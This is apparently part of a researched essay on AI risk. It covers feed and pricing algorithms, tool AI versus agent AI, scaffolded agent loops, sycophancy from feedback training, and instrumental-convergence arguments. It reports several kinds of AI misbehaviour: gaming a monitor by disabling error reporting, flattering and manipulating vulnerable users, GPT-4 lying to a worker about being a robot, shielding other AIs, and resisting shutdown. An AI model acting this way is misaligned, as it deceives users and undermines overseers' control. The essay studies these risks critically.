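*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people in the United States from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. One alternative moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also moved down insults and outrage. Two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both parties and the other with posts that defied stereotypes of them. The fifth added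 news from credible outlets.

Taken together, the alternative rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, narrowing the gap between warmth toward one's own party and toward the other by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, but the average gap in the United States has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes a day, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

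Google's Jigsaw unit helped fund the two alternatives that used its classifiers, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper. Only two of the five rankings reduced polarization significantly on their own. One was Jigsaw's ranking against insults and outrage, and the other was the addition of news, which had no such connection to Jigsaw. About 17,100 people installed the extension, but the final survey received only 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout rates differed between the groups. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect could be larger if participants' phone feeds were changed too.

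Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm by randomly assigning 4,965 active users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who normally used the chronological feed and switched to the algorithmic one became more conservative on an index of views about policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither party loyalty nor affective polarization changed.

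Switching the algorithm off had no effect on people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues favor the explanation that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. New users of the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of its posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher. People who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found through it, so much of its influence remained.

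This explanation fits the data, but the two groups also differed from the start. About three quarters of participants had been on the default algorithmic feed, while the rest had chosen the chronological one. People who make that choice may respond differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry, though such adjustments can't cover every aspect of personality. Most participants also self-reported whether they had stuck to their assigned feed.

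The conservative shift could be a by-product of optimizing for engagement, or X's owner could have wanted it, in which case it would not be a proxy failure. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work that found Twitter's algorithm favoring right-wing content from its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Deliberate design by Musk therefore can't fully explain the shift, but this finding doesn't rule out later changes.

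Piccardi and colleagues ran two shorter, more targeted experiments on X in the summer of 2024. For a week, a browser extension changed how often 1,256 users saw posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, which normally made up about a tenth of their feeds. One experiment moved these posts far down the feed, cutting exposure by 91%, and participants became 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). The other added such posts, increasing exposure by 23%, and participants became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

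Both intervals come close to zero, so neither result is strong evidence alone, but matching results in opposite directions make a causal effect more credible. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so few can have been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The only measurement of feelings after the study ended came the next day, when the changes in anger and sadness that appeared during scrolling had gone. Piccardi and colleagues work at universities and needed no help from X. Some of them also worked on Stray and colleagues' study, so the two teams overlap.

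The main evidence on the other side comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. In one, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments on Facebook removed reshared posts or reduced content from politically like-minded sources, and also had no detectable effect on polarization.

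Meta paid the research costs but did not pay the academics, who had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" because Meta's staff handled the data and knew what else the researchers might have asked for. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its standard ranking around the election. The comparison group may therefore have seen a tamer feed than usual.

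Even with these reservations, the Meta experiments are strong evidence that turning off a ranking algorithm for three months does little to change people's politics. They are weaker evidence about the effects of turning one on. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from turning an algorithm off, but they did find one from turning it on, which they would have missed if they had studied only people who already used it. The evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see is much stronger than the evidence that it changes what they believe, and the changes in belief that researchers have found were small.

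All these experiments could also miss effects on whole communities, because they changed the feeds of scattered individuals while everyone else kept posting for the usual algorithm. If an algorithm rewards angry posts for years, people may write more of them, and these will also appear in chronological feeds. The comparisons would then understate the harm. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility, but it remains a hypothesis, since researchers can't easily run a platform twice with the same people.

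### Pricing algorithms

A narrow optimizer can also cause harm by adapting to other optimizers. Many sellers use software that sets prices to maximize profit. In a hypothetical market, two sellers each earn 10 a day if both charge high prices. A seller that undercuts the other earns 15 that day, but the rival then cuts its price too, and both earn 4 a day for the next three days before prices recover. A one-step optimizer undercuts, because 15 is more than 10. A system that looks four days ahead keeps its price high, because that earns 40 over the four days, while undercutting earns 15 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 27. As with the feed, a longer horizon makes it worthwhile to give up an immediate gain.

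*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) found that simple reinforcement learners can come to collude on prices with no instruction to cooperate and no means of communicating. The learners repeatedly set prices in a simulated market and typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When the researchers forced one learner to cut its price, its rival cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This learned punishment made undercutting unprofitable.

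They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this in an unchanging market, conditions few real sellers could provide. But real prices offer some evidence too. Assad and colleagues (2020) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins didn't change if only one appeared to have adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both had. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in pricing patterns, so the figure is uncertain. Still, the result is what we would expect if the harm came from the interaction between the two systems.

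Here the target is a good proxy for what the operator wants. The sellers want profit, and the software earns it for them at their customers' expense. A feed's operator may likewise be content with a system that serves its users badly. The important gap is often between the optimizer's target and the interests of the people it affects, and the operator may have no reason to close it.

### The 2010 flash crash

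On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day. According to a joint report by the two main US market regulators that September, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

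Trading volume was a proxy for the market's ability to absorb the sales. Heavy trading normally means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Each trade added to the volume, and higher volume made the selling program sell faster. If this raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, for example, the program would increase its sales from 900 a minute to 1,800, even though no new buyers had arrived.

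The program finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size, which also took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours. As other firms' programs detected unusual prices and withdrew, some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

How much of the crash this program caused is still disputed. The exchange that handled the contracts objected that the program's sales were a small share of trading, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. But none of these explanations requires that any program malfunctioned or aimed at a crash. Each program followed a narrow rule that was tolerable on its own, and no single operator could see or control their combined effect. The fall in the futures market ended after the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped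 trading for five seconds, long enough for buyers to return.

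## How each kind of system gains the property it lacks

A safeguard designed for a broad system without goals may fail once somebody gives the system a goal, and a safeguard that relies on a feed's small range of actions may fail once the feed can write its own posts. Turning a broad predictor into an agent takes only a few lines of ordinary software. Narrow optimizers are harder to broaden. A Go engine, for example, will not learn chemistry however much Go it plays. When a narrow optimizer's target ends up in a broad system, it is usually because developers trained a general model to pursue it.

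### The case for tool AI

Karnofsky's 2012 proposal, which prompted Yudkowsky's objection about displaying plans, compared a tool with an agent. Both programs first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for its user, including the likely results and some good alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps is such a tool. Nothing in the program depends on whether the driver follows its directions, so nothing would lead it to deceive anyone.

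In the full argument, which appears in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky distinguishes this idea from earlier work on oracles. That work mostly concerned an agent with its own goals, locked in a box and forced to answer questions, whereas Karnofsky's tool has no goals. He expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, because programmers could run nearly all existing software as one. Even Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its top answers with their scores instead of speaking one.

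Karnofsky also answered some likely objections. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting them and let people decide. If it helped to improve AI, the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. The hardest objection was that people might build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. Karnofsky replied that this would call for security measures to stop them, rather than theories about how to make agents friendly. He may be right, but his reply implies that tool AI stays safe only as long as everyone who has it chooses to keep it a tool. The two programs differ in a single step, so a programmer could turn the tool into an agent by replacing "summarize" with "execute".

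Yudkowsky doubted that tools were the default. As *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* points out, a computer reallocates its memory without asking permission, and a car changes its fuel mix without waiting for approval. People notice the software that consults them and overlook the much larger amount that doesn't. Programmers tend to keep a person involved only where that person's contribution still outweighs the delay.

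### Why agents tend to replace tools

The essayist Gwern developed this point into an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person needs six minutes to check each piece of an AI system's work, that person can check only ten pieces an hour, however fast the system produces them.

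| Time the AI takes | Total with the check | Speed-up from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 66 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 times |
| 36 seconds | 6.6 minutes | 11 times |

A person's check adds little to the total time when the AI is slow, but takes up most of it when the AI is fast. The person's contribution may also shrink. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People also generally want the result more than the advice, as a driver wants to reach a destination more than to be given directions.

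The table leaves out the damage that errors cause. If a reviewer regularly catches serious mistakes, the slower arrangement can still be better. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The argument is therefore good evidence about what companies will want to build, but weaker evidence about what they will do where errors do serious damage and people can spot them.

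Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose its actions can decide which examples to learn from, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that adapts to early results, for instance, can often stop sooner than one with a fixed number of patients. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

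The proof compares the best possible systems, which people may not be able to build. Many of Gwern's examples also involve choices inside the computation. Language models use attention, which gives some words in the input more weight than others, but a model can do this without anyone having selected its answers for their effects on the world. A predictor can also take longer on a hard question and remain a non-agent. Running experiments is different because it requires the power to act. The argument therefore shows that tools will lose some ability, mainly where learning requires intervention, but it doesn't show that every intelligent system must pursue goals in the world.

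Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the papers on oracles discussed earlier, suggested another route in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose a tool must find the best plan for reaching some goal with its owner's resources. The tool is itself one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so a good plan for almost any goal is to let the tool act. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might have the owner copy the software into an agent, or make the owner so dependent on the tool's advice that following it becomes routine.

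One commenter objected that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool told to do a limited task and stop will stop. Armstrong replied that stopping after it suggests a plan doesn't limit what the plan contains. That is right, but it matters only for tools that search widely enough to find plans that use the tool itself. A route planner searches only roads. But a general chatbot with no hidden motive might correctly advise a firm with a backlog of customer emails to let the chatbot send the replies, and the firm might take that advice.

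### The scaffold loop

The step from adviser to agent is now routine engineering. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which describes software for running robots with a general model, sets out a loop that coding agents also use:

1. The scaffold gathers the instructions, a record of what has happened so far and any new observations.
2. The model reads all this and names the next action, such as moving an arm or running a program.
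3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model gives a reply that names no action.

A model that can only estimate probabilities needs one more rule to pursue a goal. The scaffold lists possible actions, has the model estimate the probability of reaching the goal after each one, and carries out the action with the highest estimate. The same rule turned the chess network into a player, but this model's estimates cover far more than chess.

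In an invented example, a company's website keeps failing, so an engineer sets up such a loop with the goal "the monitoring program reports no errors in the next hour".

| Possible action | Chance of no reported errors | Chance that the site works |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 40% | 40% |
| Undo yesterday's update | 75% | 75% |
| Switch off error reporting | 99% | 5% |

The loop would switch off error reporting even if every number in the table were accurate. If the engineer had asked about the last column instead, the loop would have undone the update. The predictor has no preference between the two. The harmful choice comes from a poor proxy and a rule that selects the highest number, as it does in a feed. But this loop can evaluate any action its scaffold can carry out.

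Bengio and colleagues accept that asking Scientist AI, their non-agentic design, for plans could introduce some agency, even though nobody rewarded it during training. Picking plans that are likely to succeed can mimic reward maximization. A plan that has to satisfy both a difficult goal and a safety rule may also depend on a loophole in the rule. They count the predictor's lack of memory between questions as a protection, but a scaffold's record can supply that memory, as the board does for the chess network.

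Even without a loop, an ordinary language model can imitate the people who wrote the text it learned from, and those people had goals. *AI Safety* suggests that such imitation could explain some puzzling behavior that doesn't help with any task a user has set, such as AI systems breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems.

### Separate services and shared predictors

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents the best-developed case against this pessimism. Drexler argues that people want AI to perform tasks, and that many separate systems can perform them without any one system running everything. Together these systems could be as general as any single agent, and some of them would develop new systems. Each could have extensive knowledge and still have a limited job. For instance, a translation system might use broad knowledge of the world only to translate.

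Developers could keep control of this arrangement by limiting the information each component receives and retains, testing components one at a time, and having independently built systems check one another's work for faults. Combining the same abilities in one self-directed agent would make these measures harder to apply and, in Drexler's view, would add nothing that users need. He also argues that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, as opposed to the many smaller tasks that support those decisions.

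Drexler sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that several services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Advanced services would also make dangerous agents easier to build, and he expects people to build them unless someone prevents it. But he argues that by the time such agents arrived, the world would already have powerful tools for understanding and containing them.

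The computer scientist Boaz Barak defends a different kind of separation in *GPT as an intelligence forklift*, a 2023 post. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, though the forklift has no plans of its own. Barak argues that a language model trained on prediction provides intelligence in the same way. By his estimate, prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computation used to train the chatbots of the time, and the training that turned them into assistants was a small addition. He expects this to continue because a network can learn from trillions of pieces of existing text far more easily than it can act trillions of times and wait for rewards.

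Barak accepts that people will build agents. He expects many of them to share the same kind of predictor, which makes a world of many competing agents more likely than one with a single dominant agent. He says that world would be different but not necessarily safer. A commenter on the post replied that such a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition pushes people to do so.

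A non-agent's share of the computation is a poor guide to how stable it is, because a very simple rule can supply the goal, as in the chess player. Similarly, a forklift can do nearly all the lifting while the driver, who uses almost no energy, decides where the load goes.

### How the predictions have fared

By late 2026 general models could carry out long tasks with little help. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures this ability with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and that public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. It estimated that the time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, or grew about tenfold each year. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that progress had already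 outgrown the organization's first set of tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less.

These tasks mostly involve software and have answers that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links a similar acceleration to the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, and warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check. A long time horizon shows that a model can finish work people give it, but doesn't show that it has goals of its own. Even so, an agent that does more than a day's skilled work unaided is very different from a route planner.

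Gwern's economic prediction has therefore held up much better than Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would mostly take the form of tools. Developers can still separate advice from action, as Karnofsky said, but the leading companies sell systems that both advise and act. Drexler was right that agents would arrive as products, alongside much other AI. But one general model often does work he expected many specialised systems to share, so developers have fewer boundaries between components where they can limit what each one knows.

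*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, found that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation, which implies that it had not yet done so. That supports Barak's view that prediction accounted for most of the computation. But it also suggests that a fairly small amount of outcome-based training was enough to turn a large predictor into a capable agent. If so, a powerful system that is not an agent needs relatively little further training to become a powerful agent.

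### A bound on goals that arise by accident

LawZero accepts that people will want agents and tries to ensure that the predictor inside them has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a predictor with its own goals.

Training could end with any of a huge number of possible predictors. Each has a loss, which measures how far its answers depart from an honest ideal: the probabilities that follow from the training data and a broad set of starting assumptions. The paper sorts predictors into bands with nearly equal loss. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers at all, even with a guardrail that withholds answers the predictor itself rates as risky. The bound is

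chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply the share within a band. If R were one in 10 million and C were 1,000, for example, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

The chance of a dangerous result is the average share of dangerous predictors across the bands, weighted by the chance of ending in each band. No band's share can exceed C × R, so the average cannot either. Showing that C and R are small is harder than proving this bound.

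The argument that R is small starts from the premise that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 risky replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

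The paper offers that number only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But real errors often have a common cause. If one predictor in 1,000 failed to recognise emotional dependence, and this gap led it to approve all 10,000 replies, the share would be one in 1,000. The paper argues that broad errors tend to move a predictor into a different band, but this doesn't improve the simple bound, because R is the largest share in any band. An appendix develops a version that treats the bands separately. The case for a small R is plausible for harms that need elaborate deception, but much less convincing for harms that could follow from one blind spot.

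The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariant training. If nothing in training rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, the process has no direct reason to seek out the dangerous ones. It could still favor them by accident, and the paper assumes that this effect is limited. It also makes several other assumptions:

- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions so that even honest answers would lead to harm.
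- The training data distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain human goals instead of adopting them. For this reason the design doesn't start from an existing language model.
- The guardrail would be good enough if the predictor were perfectly honest. Many answers that each add an acceptable amount of risk could otherwise add up to a large one.

Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. The bound is best read as a list of conditions that would have to hold, which is more than most safety claims provide.

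The argument's exclusions matter more for whether a non-agent remains one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, hostile prompts, groups of interacting predictors and larger agentic systems built on the predictor. The bound therefore doesn't cover the website loop, whose predictor could be honest about every action, and so pass as safe, while the scaffold switched off error reporting. LawZero is itself working on agentic extensions and would use the predictor to veto an agent's riskier actions. If the paper's assumptions hold, a predictor is unlikely to acquire goals during training, but anyone with access to it can still give it goals afterwards.

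### From a narrow target to a broad repertoire

Narrow systems can gain breadth by working together. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a general non-agent to generate training data for specialists, and leaving out skills such as persuasion and hacking so that no specialist could escape human control on its own. But they warn that narrow agents with complementary skills might collude, or that one might create a more capable version of itself. Both possibilities are still speculative.

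A much more common route starts from a general chatbot. When a developer trains it for approval or time spent, it acquires the same target as a recommender. But while a recommender's feed can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot can write a compliment, an argument or a reason to keep talking, and fit it to what the user just said. Drexler foresaw "enormous scope for high-level AI systems to please the people they harm".

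The usual method begins by asking people to choose between pairs of replies. Developers train a reward model, a separate network that gives each reply a score r, so that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers then train the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. With the standard form of this penalty, an ideally trained chatbot would give each reply its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the reply's score and β sets the strength of the penalty.

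This can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. Suppose people choose a flattering reply over an accurate one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in score of about 0.2. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.05, the trained model will be e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to give the flattering reply as the accurate one, so it will flatter the user roughly 98% of the time.

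Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, and higher than a correction with a helpful explanation in 45% of the hardest cases.

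Those models are long out of date, but the test of the reward model is useful because it shows directly that the training rewarded flattery to some extent. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so approval isn't the only cause. The models presumably picked up that earlier sycophancy from their training text, in which people flatter one another.

A widely used product showed the same problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Some testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but it did well on the standard evaluations and users in a small trial seemed to like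 it. Because this is OpenAI's own account of an update that changed several things at once, it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. It does show that a trial on live users can favor a more sycophantic model, much as platforms' trials can favor a more engaging feed.

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, has optimized for engagement directly. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a reward model on signs of engagement in users' conversations. The chatbot then generated several replies and used the reward model to reject those with low scores. In trials on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The language model was small and weak even for its time.

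Longer conversations aren't necessarily harmful, and the Chai trials didn't measure whether people were better off. Williams, Carroll and colleagues looked for harm by training language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy and booking travel (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. An operator who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

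Further safety training and using other models to filter out bad replies helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. As in the studies of simulated feeds, the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the 2% figure doesn't measure how common such people are. The study mainly shows that breadth helps a system pursue a narrow target. A feed needs a history of clicks to tell users apart, while a language model can often do so from a few sentences.

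Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide the missing evidence about real people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. These participants also rated the replies higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

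In the study by Velez and colleagues, by contrast, people were less willing to keep using a chatbot that covertly argued against their views. Training on users' feedback would therefore probably discourage a chatbot from arguing this way and reward it for telling people they are right.

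## Whether combining breadth and agency creates a new danger

A language model without goals does little harm unless people act on its answers, and a recommender system can act only through its feed. A general agent has neither limitation. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three of their pillars of agency to threaten human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most threats of this kind. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* similarly attributes the danger to the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. It describes the risks of AI tools as different in kind, because people can govern these tools as they govern other powerful technologies.

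This position combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Breadth and agency together do more harm than either does alone.
- Together they produce a kind of harm that neither produces alone.
- Catastrophe requires both.

A general agent could easily be worse than a chatbot, even if a chatbot in the wrong hands could also cause a catastrophe. Someone can therefore accept that combining breadth and agency increases the danger but reject the claim that a catastrophe requires both.

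### Testing for an interaction

Statisticians say that two factors interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If H is the expected harm from a system, the interaction between breadth and agency is

I = H(both) − H(breadth only) − H(agency only) + H(neither)

The last term adds back the background harm once, because subtracting the two middle terms removes it twice. If I is zero, the combined harm is the sum of the separate harms. If I is greater than zero, the combination causes additional harm.

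In a hypothetical example, a system escapes human control only if it can work out how to escape and would act on what it worked out. Its chance of escaping in a year is the chance of the first condition multiplied by the chance of the second.

| System | Can work out a way | Would act on it | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither broad nor an agent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Broad non-agent | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
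| Narrow optimizer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broad agent | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |

In this case, almost all of the broad agent's risk comes from the interaction between breadth and agency. The other systems still carry some risk, but someone deciding what to build could reasonably treat them as a different kind of problem.

A positive interaction doesn't prove that the combination creates a new kind of harm. In the earlier example of biological attacks, the expected deaths were 11 a year with neither AI system, 20 with the assistant, 101 with the design tool and 200 with both, if the assistant helped novices use the design tool. The interaction is 200 − 20 − 101 + 11 = 90 deaths a year, but the kind of harm is the same in every case. The interaction almost disappears when measured as a ratio, because the assistant multiplies deaths by 1.8 without the design tool and by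 2.0 with it. A better test is therefore whether a specific harm, such as loss of control, is close to zero unless breadth and agency are both present.

Nobody has measured all four quantities for loss of control, and doing so would require an actual loss of control. The case for a large interaction therefore rests on an argument about how agents behave and on experiments with much smaller harms.

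### The power-seeking argument

The basic idea is that an agent can have a reason to resist people without disliking them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a chess program. If its goal is to play good chess, and it cannot play when turned off, it should try to avoid being turned off. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) popularized the general version, known as the "instrumental convergence" thesis. It holds that agents with many different final goals are likely to pursue the same intermediate ones, including preserving themselves, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their thinking and technology, and acquiring more resources.

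Applied to broad and narrow systems, the argument has four premises:

1. Resources and continued operation are useful for a wide range of goals.
2. Only a broad system can see this and find ways to exploit it outside its assigned task.
3. Only an agent will act on what it sees.
4. Some broad agents will have goals that conflict with human interests, and enough ability to get their way.

A real chess engine shows why the second premise matters. It has a goal, and being turned off would prevent it from winning, but it never protects itself because it only compares chess moves and doesn't represent its off switch, electricity supply or programmer. A base language model has the opposite limitation. It can describe all of these things in detail, but it has no goal that protecting itself would serve. Omohundro's conclusion applies to a system that has both the engine's goal and the language model's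 knowledge.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an early case of an AI trying to get around a problem instead of solving it directly. During testing, GPT-4 needed to pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. It asked a human worker for help and, when the worker asked whether it was a robot, said it had a vision impairment. Researchers helped with several of the steps, so GPT-4 was far from carrying out an independent plan. But a narrow image classifier could not have asked anyone for help and could only have kept trying to read the puzzle.

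Joe Carlsmith gives a more careful version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Strategic awareness means that their plans use a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith argues that such systems will become feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive. He argues that some would then seek power and permanently disempower humanity. He multiplied rough probabilities for these premises to estimate the chance of this catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

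Carlsmith defines advanced capability as outperforming the best humans at "some set of tasks" that confer significant power, so a system that was superb at hacking and persuasion could qualify even if it knew little about medicine or literature. Strategic awareness requires some breadth, since a system must understand people and institutions to plan around them, but perhaps much less than a leading chatbot has. An agent could also make up for gaps in its own knowledge by querying a separate predictor.

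### Would agents with random goals seek power?

The critics' best point is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would require too much sacrifice and would probably fail. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, therefore tests what an agent would choose rather than what it would benefit from having. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring resources would just delay the delivery.

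Gallow finds that random desires bias Sia towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its existing desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia can take a prize today or wait for one of four others. If all five prizes are equally likely to be the one it wants most, it will wait in 80% of cases. Gallow argues that this only superficially resembles the beginning of a desire for power. In another example, Sia can end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and if it survives, it faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so a randomly selected Sia is biased towards playing it, whereas a drive for self-preservation would favor ending the game.

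Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false, and that it does not make catastrophe the default result of superintelligence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that Gallow's analysis still finds biases toward preserving desires and keeping options open. That is true, but a bias can raise the probability of an act and still leave it low. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the finding about desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

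Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the argument into three increasingly strong claims: power would help with many goals, many agents would pursue it, and they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the last supports predictions of catastrophe. Most people would find more money useful and would do some work to get it, but very few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An AI agent may also have several goals that limit how far it pursues any one of them.

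Thorstad also criticises a mathematical version of the argument, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Turner and colleagues count the ways of assigning rewards to possible states of the world. In a simplified example, an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If the rewards are shuffled at random, shutdown will be the best state in only a quarter of cases, so most such agents would avoid it.

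Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland contains nine states in which the agent counts sheep in slightly different ways, and three states lie outside it, three quarters of randomly rewarded agents would choose to count sheep forever. A sensible agent would presumably treat all nine states as much the same. But if the number of states matters so little in Dreamland, it is unclear why we should rely on it in the original example. Training also doesn't shuffle rewards at random. Thorstad compares the theorem to telling someone who helps an old lady cross the road that most rearrangements of their values would have led them to rob, blackmail or murder her.

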